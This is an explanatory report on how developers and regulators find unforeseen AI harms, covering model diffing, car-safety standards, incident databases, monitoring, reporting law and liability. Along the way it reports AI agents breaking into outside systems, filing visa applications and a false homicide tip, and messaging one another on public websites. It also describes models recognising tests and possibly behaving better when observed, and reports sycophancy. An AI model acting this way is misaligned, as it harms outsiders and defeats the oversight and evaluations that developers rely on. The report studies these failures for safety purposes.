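A developer can also ask what has changed since the last model, without specifying what kind of change matters. Researchers call this model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version that needs only the models' answers. They sent the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations, to two models. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a claim,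 such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers checked the claims on 500 new prompts with two measures:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears more in the predicted model ÷ prompts where it appears

One model had been trained on risky financial advice, and the method reported that the model gave dangerous or unethical advice. This claim had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. A developer who looked only for common differences would have missed the most important one.

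The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. This change is harmless, but the comparison revealed it without anyone asking about tables, so it might also have revealed a harmful change of similar size.

The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption rarely affected the answers to these prompts, so there was nothing to compare. A bank using such a model might discover the effect only when customers asked for career or investment advice.

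Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, examined the models' internal workings instead. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and a program can learn to describe these as combinations of recurring patterns. Their program reserved some patterns for each of the two models and shared the rest between them. A language model then labelled each pattern from the text that activated it. The researchers chose patterns whose labels sounded worrying and strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

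Researchers found a pattern they had not known about in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted material. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. But most of the patterns that their program assigned to a single model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs; for instance, a pattern for belief in American superiority appeared in only four out of five. A harmful pattern with a dull label might also be missed at the first selection.

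Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, which is plausible because the previous version was much less flattering. But comparing two models can't reveal a fault they share, so it is a poor defence against harms that have been present from the beginning or that grow a little with every release. A company could catch some gradual harms by also comparing each new model with one from several years ago.

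### A standard from the car industry

Car makers have a more systematic approach to failures that nobody has named. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that is working as designed. In 2021, for example, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car repeatedly slowing down because it mistook a low yellow moon for an amber traffic light. No part had broken, but the designers had apparently not prepared the car well enough for a moon that looked like that.

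The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car meets a pedestrian in daylight and stops | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An untried combination of road, weather and traffic that the car would handle well | An untried combination that it would handle badly |

Engineers begin with the known hazards. They look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that could expose those weaknesses, then improve the car or restrict where it may drive itself until the remaining risk is acceptable. For instance, if the software can't cope with heavy rain, the car might hand control back to the driver when it rains.

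Unknown hazards need a different kind of testing. Engineers drive long distances on ordinary roads and run simulations with randomly chosen conditions, without a particular failure in mind. When they find a hazard, it moves into the known area, where they can deal with it. They don't expect to empty the unknown hazardous area, but they aim to shrink it until they have good reason to think the risk is acceptably low.

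Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 12 years to drive that far. Car makers therefore rely on simulation, design analysis and monitoring after sale as well as road tests.

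Some of these ideas suit general-purpose AI. A developer can make the search for unknown failures a separate job, with its own staff, budget and conditions for release, though most AI companies' published frameworks contain no process for this. It can also turn every failure it discovers into a permanent test.

As with older ways of finding hazards, the main difficulty is that general-purpose AI has too many uses. Engineers can describe most driving in terms of roads, weather, speed and other traffic, but the uses of ChatGPT keep changing, so the "unknown" area can grow even while the model stays the same. OpenAI says it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year before the GPT-4o episode.

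Hazards on the road are also easier to recognise. A crash is obvious within seconds, while a flattering reply may seem helpful until somebody acts on it. Other drivers rarely try to cause a crash, whereas many people enjoy getting round a chatbot's safeguards.

A narrower product fits the standard better. A hospital could limit a chatbot to booking appointments, list the situations the chatbot should handle and test unusual combinations of them, such as a patient who has two names and needs an interpreter. The hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the underlying model.

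### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests look artificial.

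Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a record came from a test.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not act on the thought if it does. In one set of tests for scheming, 26.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs included written reasoning that mentioned being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is.

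Developers can make tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a model checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Together with better instructions, this roughly halved how often Claude models showed that they suspected a test. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the researchers had hidden the temptations so well that the models never noticed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a more realistic test can therefore be misleading too.

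Replaying real conversations with a new model avoids most of the artificial clues. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, about the same as for real conversations. Agents are harder to test this way, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of an agent's actions, and gave it access to the original records, copies of the code and read-only connections to other services. When they showed GPT-5.4 a real run and an imitation side by side, it mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

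Even realistic tests have a drawback if models learn from them to suspect that any situation is a test. That habit can be dangerous in real situations. In Anthropic's break-ins, the models treated real computers as part of a simulation.

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running more tests it recognises will not expose the problem. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests began to come to light when researchers in West Virginia put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The researchers were not looking for cheating software, but they found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and this difference prompted an investigation.

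## Finding unforeseen harm after release

AI products need to be checked in ordinary use, because some harms will get past every test done before release. Someone has to notice the harm, and reports of it have to reach people who can act on them.

### One false note in a medical record

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The scribe wrongly recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Her case is number 1695 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

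To protect the next patient from the same mistake, people have to complete seven steps, and they can fail at any of them:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The patient or the doctor reads the note and sees the mistake | Many patients never read their notes, and a busy doctor may trust them |
| Report | One of them tells somebody outside the clinic | The patient is embarrassed or doesn't know whom to tell |
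| Pool | Somebody collects reports from different clinics | Clinics, journalists and the scribe's maker each have a few and don't share them |
| Detect a pattern | An analyst sees that one product makes this mistake unusually often | The reports don't name the product |
| Investigate | Engineers work out why it happens | The clinic has deleted the recording |
| Fix | The maker changes the product, and clinics correct their records | Other doctors and insurers still have copies of the false note |
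| Tell others | The maker warns other clinics and their patients | It is afraid of lawsuits or lost sales |

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scribe puts a false statement in the records of 2,000 patients. One in ten notices, one in 20 of those reports it outside the clinic, and half of the reports reach the same register:

reports in the register = 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

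The true number of cases would be 400 times the five in the register, but calculating it requires knowing all three fractions, and for most AI products nobody does. Someone who saw only the register might reasonably think the problem was tiny.

Green's case reached the third step because a journalist wrote about it. Australia's ABC published the story in August 2026, and it was added to the database about five weeks later. American officials already collect reports of aviation incidents and faulty medical devices, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), they had no central database for AI. Researchers and international bodies such as the OECD have done most of the collecting of reports of harm to the public.

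### Public records of incidents

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) counted 1,597 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 27 July 2026. By September, the database's incident numbers had reached 1697. Members of the public and experts submit the reports, most of which come from the news, so a journalist usually has to cover an incident before it can appear in the database.

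The database also includes many intentional harms. Of five recent entries on its front page in September, four described people misusing a system on purpose, including two police officers who used licence-plate cameras to track women. The fifth, about Green, described an error that nobody wanted. One of the police cases dated from 2022, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that late additions like this change the totals for past years. A graph may therefore show fewer incidents last year only because people haven't finished entering them.

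The OECD's monitor is larger and more automated. It follows mainstream news around the world every day, according to OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026). It was adding about 330 reports a month when the AI Incident Database had 1,140 incidents in total, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. An AI program classifies the stories, sometimes interpreting "incident" and "hazard" broadly. One entry on the OECD website counts students' use of smart glasses to cheat in exams as an incident, because cheating harms the fairness of exams. Another classifies as a hazard an article that warned about AI-assisted attacks on banks but described no particular attack.

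A third record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model reads the reports and rates each incident's severity for 13 kinds of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The MIT researchers who run the tracker say that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the model can only rate incidents that have been reported, and a harm that no newspaper covers will probably be absent from all three records.

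These records show what kinds of harm are possible. A company that makes AI scribes can read about Green's case and test its own product for invented drug use. The records can't show how common a harm is, and a product may have many entries just because it is well known.

### What developers can see in use

A developer that runs its own model can look for harm directly in people's conversations, without waiting for a complaint. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so tiny percentages represent a great many people:

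| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI called these conversations extremely rare, and the percentages are small, but 1.2 million people is roughly the population of Brussels. A tester who read 1,000 users' conversations would expect to find only one or two people with signs of suicidal planning.

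The figures are also easy to get wrong. Suppose that 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It will flag 504,000 people correctly and about 799,000 by mistake. A company that counted the flags would report 1.3 million, more than twice the true number. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

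The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. About one in 20 American adults has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To find out whether a chatbot makes them better or worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use it.

Monitoring led to changes. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on a new version of its model, and estimated that it gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in these kinds of conversation. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9 per cent, and that figure can't be applied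 to the 1.2 million people in the table. The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its routine tests for future models.

OpenAI began by defining the kinds of harm it wanted to measure. This works for psychosis, which doctors already know how to recognise, but it wouldn't reveal a problem nobody had defined. Monitoring also requires software, and sometimes people, to examine some of the most private things users write. If a developer has published its model's weights, it can't see conversations with copies that other people run.

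### Searching the records of agents

A developer can miss harm in its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It had overlooked another group of tests with internet access. Staff noticed those tests in August while assembling records for METR, which led them to a fourth break-in.

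Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records (about 2 per cent) to Claude for a closer look. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Yet in late September, the company discovered the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The search may not have included those records, or it may have found them and rated them as less serious. Either way, it did not settle what Anthropic's models had done to outsiders.

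METR has since judged Anthropic's monitoring from outside. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version of the company's report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

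Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't search the records for incidents the company had missed. Anthropic could also veto the review or cut parts of it, though it made no cuts. This makes the criticisms more credible than the reassurance, since a company with a veto has no reason to let unfair criticism through. METR expects later reviews to have more access.

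### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. After thalidomide, governments set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme of 1964. Most side effects still go unreported, and regulators often don't know exactly how many people take a drug. They therefore compare reports with other reports, using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

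PRR = (share of this product's reports that name the effect) ÷ (share of all other products' reports that name it)

Imagine a regulator that collects complaints about companion chatbots. It has 1,000 reports about one chatbot, of which 40 say that a teenager has stopped seeing friends. It has 5,000 reports about all the others, of which 50 say the same:

PRR = (40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 5,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4

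Complaints about this chatbot are four times as likely to mention lost friends. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed treating a drug's side effect as a signal if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The complaints about lost friends easily meet all three criteria.

A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot causes the harm. A television programme about the chatbot might have prompted 30 of the 40 reports. Without those 30, 10 of 970 reports would name the effect, and the ratio would be about 1. The chatbot might also attract teenagers who were already losing friends.

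The ratio can rise when nothing about the harm has changed. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 complaints were about billing. If the company fixes its billing system and those complaints stop, the next 500 complaints will still include 40 about lost friends, and the ratio will rise to 8. A real harm can also go undetected. If every companion chatbot isolates teenagers equally, each will have a ratio of about 1.

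The regulator should therefore start by checking the 40 reports for whether the teenagers lost their friends before or after they began using the chatbot, and whether things improved when they stopped. It could then compare users with similar teenagers who don't use companion chatbots. In the meantime, it could ask the company to limit late-night use.

Analysts of AI incidents can't yet do much of what drug regulators do with reports of side effects. They need to know which product each report concerns, but Chincholikar and Chawla found that 398 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database named only individuals or generic actors, not an identifiable organisation. Drug regulators also use a standard vocabulary for side effects. AI incident reports have no such vocabulary, so one parent may call a child "withdrawn" and another "addicted". A drug also stays the same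 for years, while a developer may change a chatbot every few weeks, so reports about one version can be counted against the next.

### Who has to report what

Legal duties to report could supply some of the missing information. The current rules differ a good deal in what they cover and how binding they are:

| Rule | What companies should report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
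| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
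| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Take effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| White House demand of 9 October | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| Federal practices of 16 October | Agents that break their operators' limits, and near misses | Depends on the case | Voluntary |

According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), the EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's narrower definition mostly covers catastrophes, deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, and models that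 deceive their developers in ways that materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met the threshold in these state laws. The EU's position is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in, because it killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

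After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents, repair the harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat. It called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused. The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

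A week after the demand, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits set by its operator. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat it as instructed, so it isn't a control incident.

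Several of the ten practices address steps where Green's case could fail. Companies should give outsiders a way to report incidents, test their own monitoring, keep evidence, and make sure the agent is contained before restarting it. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. Green's case would probably fall outside these practices, because they are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and a scribe that mishears a patient hasn't broken any limit. It might fall outside the other rules too, unless a doctor acted on the false note and seriously injured her.

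### The dispute over what should be reportable

In September, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written messages to one another on several public websites, including a disused German wiki. Its officials had known about this for weeks. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework. Hennis argues that EU law did have a reporting standard, but that agents' messages on a wiki fell well below the threshold for reporting.

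People who want broader rules think such events should count because they can warn of worse ones. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes this case for near misses, which can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. A collection of near misses could also help officials distinguish a new kind of failure from one that existing security practice can handle. If agents at five companies had each used a public website to pass messages, no single company would know that the behaviour was common.

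Others want to extend the rules to more companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. A cheaper model can still do harm if somebody lets it control a computer, so they would consider how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They would also spread the duty to report among the businesses that adapt and sell a model, because a developer can't observe what happens to a model that anyone can download. The case for this is strong, since the maker of an AI medical scribe may never have trained a frontier model but is much more likely than the model's original developer to hear from patients.

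Broader reporting rules have drawbacks. An agent may do something slightly unexpected thousands of times a day, and if companies had to report every instance, officials could miss the serious cases. Small firms would also have to spend money on paperwork. Severity scores, which the federal practices recommend, could help, but somebody has to score an unfamiliar event before anyone understands it.

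Companies also have reasons not to be candid. Hoefer points out that a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help somebody suing it. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI regulators could treat near misses the same way. Confidentiality is harder to justify when an outsider has been harmed, because that person needs the information to repair the damage.

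AI companies have recently been slow to disclose incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then sent the message to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked for comment.

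A reporting deadline would have shortened those delays, but it wouldn't have helped much with the false homicide tip, because about ten weeks passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Rules could address this by requiring companies to check their agents' outside actions within, say, a week.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to tell investors about important risks and events. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though many of the statements were generic.

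Chincholikar and Chawla looked at whether companies also mention harm that has already happened. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, mostly large technology firms such as Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. They then searched each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
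| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3 per cent |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0 per cent |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6 per cent |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2 per cent |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that companies did disclose had usually cost them money or brought legal trouble. For example, Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million after its home-pricing program led it to overpay, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with its Cruise self-driving cars.

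The researchers checked their searches by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents, and found no further disclosures. They don't accuse the companies of breaking the law, which requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. A false note in a patient's record can seriously harm her without affecting a large company's share price. Companies may also have discussed incidents on their own websites, which the study didn't cover.

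The study could include only incidents that had already attracted public attention, so investors could have read about them elsewhere. Its results are better evidence of what securities law doesn't require companies to disclose than of what companies hide. Even so, they show that a regulator looking for unforeseen harm can't rely on financial disclosure to reveal harms that cost the company little but seriously affect other people.

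### Harm that produces no incident

Some harms produce no incident that anyone could report. Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of the students on a course, and the tutor lowers their final grades by 0.4 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 34th percentile.

No student could notice this alone. A student with a disappointing grade might blame the exam, the teacher or a lack of sleep, and could not know what grade the same work would have earned without the tutor. Searching the tutor's conversations might also reveal nothing wrong. The university could discover the effect only by comparing the two halves of the course, and the result would apply only to that tutor and that way of using it.

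The number of people needed for such a comparison depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations with the usual statistical test, researchers need roughly

people in each group = 16 ÷ d²

To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, researchers need about 100 students in each group. To detect an effect of 0.05, they need about 6,400. They need more students if they assign whole classes rather than individuals, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. A single school could easily miss a small effect that would matter a lot across a country, but a company with millions of users could detect it.

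A company can look for unforeseen harm cheaply by releasing a product in stages. If it chooses the first users at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group. The company can then compare the two groups' sleep, grades or time with friends, provided that people agree to share this information. Most companies instead measure hours of use and satisfaction, which can be high even when a product does harm. A regulator could require a randomized comparison for products aimed at children.

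Once everybody has the product, there is no waiting group left to compare against, so detecting a harm that takes years to develop requires a group that goes without the product for years. Few companies would accept that, and if the product turned out to be good for people, the group would have missed the benefit. Researchers can sometimes compare schools or towns that adopted a product at different times, but the early adopters may have differed from the others to begin with.

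Comparing users with non-users also becomes unreliable when one person's use affects others. If a teacher grades on a curve, an AI tutor that makes its users learn less will raise the other students' grades, so the gap between the two groups will exaggerate the harm. In the job market, applicants who use AI to send hundreds of applications may make it harder for everyone to get an interview. The comparison could then make AI look helpful to applicants, even if they would all have been better off without it.

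## Who pays for harm that nobody foresaw

When an AI system injures someone, that person bears the cost unless an insurer or a fund covers it or a court makes someone else pay. Courts usually do that only if the person who caused the harm was at fault, and it is hard to find someone at fault for harm they could not have expected.

### What negligence requires

Most injury claims are for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this caused the harm, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the first requirement as a formula. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant who skips the precaution is careless when

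B < P × L

Suppose a developer could have spent $10,000 to stop its agent from submitting forms, and there was a 1 per cent chance that a form would cause $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, more than the precaution would have cost, so the developer should have paid for it. But if nobody in the developer's position could have known about the danger, a court would in effect treat the probability of harm as zero and require no precaution.

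The victim can then be left without compensation. In 1947, the year of Hand's ruling, two men were paralysed after minor operations at an English hospital. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the court found that the disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not learn of this danger until about 1951. The men lost their case in 1954, when Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

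Denning's view is fair to the hospital, but it leaves two paralysed men without compensation for injuries that led to a discovery that protected later patients. Many people seem to be uneasy with this kind of result. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, by Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, reports four studies of accidents between strangers. Depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of participants held people liable who had not been negligent.

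### An unforeseen kind of harm or an unforeseen cause

Many courts require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable to the defendant, but not the exact way it happened. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. He won because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could be expected to get burned.

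The owners of a wharf in Sydney lost a similar argument in 1961. Oil had leaked from a ship into the harbour, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Oil fouling the wharf was foreseeable, but the Privy Council in London treated fire as a different kind of damage.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on insecure code, without knowing that this can make a model hostile. If hackers get into a customer's system by an unexpected route, the customer has a good case against the company, because hacking is an obvious risk of insecure code. If the assistant instead urges a lonely programmer to hurt himself, the company could argue that this is a different kind of harm. That argument would have been much stronger before Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on insecure code can make a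 model hostile.

Courts have some freedom here, because they choose how to describe the harm. In 1964 an English court rejected a claim by a factory worker who was burned by hot liquid. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but a chemical reaction unknown at the time had thrown the liquid out, and the court thought this was too different. That decision is hard to reconcile with the one about the boy. A victim of a surprising AI failure could therefore win or lose depending on whether the judge describes the harm as "psychological injury" or "injury from a coding tool".

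### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must compensate anyone it hurts. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants American courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous even when everyone is careful. Courts would no longer have to work out from the latest research what counts as reasonable care. The company hosting a model and the customer using it might each be liable for all of the harm.

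Porcaro admits that this would stretch the law. Courts have traditionally applied the rule only to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas most AI break-ins have exposed data. The rule also does not always cover unforeseen harm. In 1994 the House of Lords rejected a water company's claim against a tannery whose spilled solvent had polluted the company's well. The judges held that even under this sort of strict liability, the tannery was liable only if it could have foreseen that kind of damage.

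American product liability began as strict liability, but courts now mostly apply negligence to claims about bad designs and missing warnings. They still apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. An AI model that behaves badly is usually the model its developer meant to ship, so a claim about it will probably concern its design.

### Whether makers would search harder

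The main practical argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a reason to look for unknown dangers. Suppose a product has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would cause $200 million of harm, and that a $2 million search would find the defect half the time.

value of the search = 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million = $5 million

A company that has to pay for the harm saves $5 million on average by spending $2 million to search for the defect. If courts would excuse the defect as unforeseeable, the company saves nothing by searching. Searching could even leave it worse off, because it can't call a danger unforeseeable once its own engineers have written a memo about it. The foreseeability standard only partly solves this problem, because courts may find it hard to judge how much searching is enough.

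Critics of strict liability reply that nobody can guard against a harm they can't imagine. A company can't take precautions specific to such a harm, but it can take general ones, such as limiting what its AI agents can access, or cut back on risky activities. The objection therefore weakens the case for strict liability but doesn't defeat it.

A company may also expect to pay for only part of the harm it causes. If only one victim in ten can trace the injury to the product, the search in the example is worth $500,000 to the company, and it won't spend $2 million on it. If the company has only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, and the search is worth $1.25 million to it. Strict liability works worst for harms that victims don't notice and for disasters that cost more than the company has.

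Optimism causes a similar problem. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) considers an injurer and a victim who disagree about the chance of harm. Under strict liability, the injurer takes as much care as its own belief justifies. Franzoni finds that strict liability with damages larger than the loss is the best rule when the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, and that negligence is better when the injurer thinks it is more likely.

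Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to use, and that it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Presumably they would rather control how people use a model than pay for other firms' mistakes.

### Models in which nobody knows the risk

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, compare strict liability and negligence when nobody knows about a risk at first. They assume that only the injurer can prevent harm, that the injurer can afford any damages, and that the risks of different activities are independent. If everyone knew all the risks, both rules would produce the right amount of care, as long as courts set the right standard for negligence.

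In their simplest version, a company chooses a level of care x between 0 and 1, which removes that share of the expected harm and costs x². If the harm costs z and has probability δ, the total cost to society is

x² + δz(1 − x)

This is lowest when x = δz/2. Suppose the figures are in millions of dollars, the harm costs 1, and its probability is 0.4. The best level of care is then 0.2, which costs $40,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected harm. But while nobody knows about the risk, everyone treats δ as zero and takes no care.

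Then somebody is hurt and sues, and the court learns the probability from the case. Under negligence, the court announces that 0.2 is the proper care level, and other companies can work backwards from this to a probability of 0.4. Under strict liability, the court only orders the injurer to pay, so other companies learn that the harm is possible but not how likely it is. A company that guessed 0.1 would choose a care level of 0.05, and the total cost would be $382,500 instead of $360,000.

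Chakravarty and his co-authors conclude that negligence spreads knowledge better than strict liability, but do not claim that it is better overall. Some of their examples only weakly support even that conclusion. The chemical company Dow stopped making an ingredient of the herbicide Agent Orange seven months before settling with Vietnam veterans, and America's National Football League announced new concussion rules seven months before settling with retired players. In both cases the injurer changed its behaviour before any court had set a standard of care. The lawsuits seem to have worked by drawing attention to the danger, which a lawsuit under strict liability can also do.

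The model also doesn't test whether strict liability makes companies search for risks, because people in it discover a risk only after an accident. The first victim may also fare better in the model than in a real court. The model's court normally applies its new standard to that victim's accident and awards damages, whereas Denning refused to judge the hospital by what doctors learned later.

A regulator could publish the missing information instead. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2020) studies a regulator that sets standards of care and updates its beliefs by the reverse Bayesian rule. If the regulator discovers that an activity it thought safe is risky, it needs a new standard only for that activity. If it discovers a new and worse kind of harm that several activities can cause, it has to tighten the standard for each of them.

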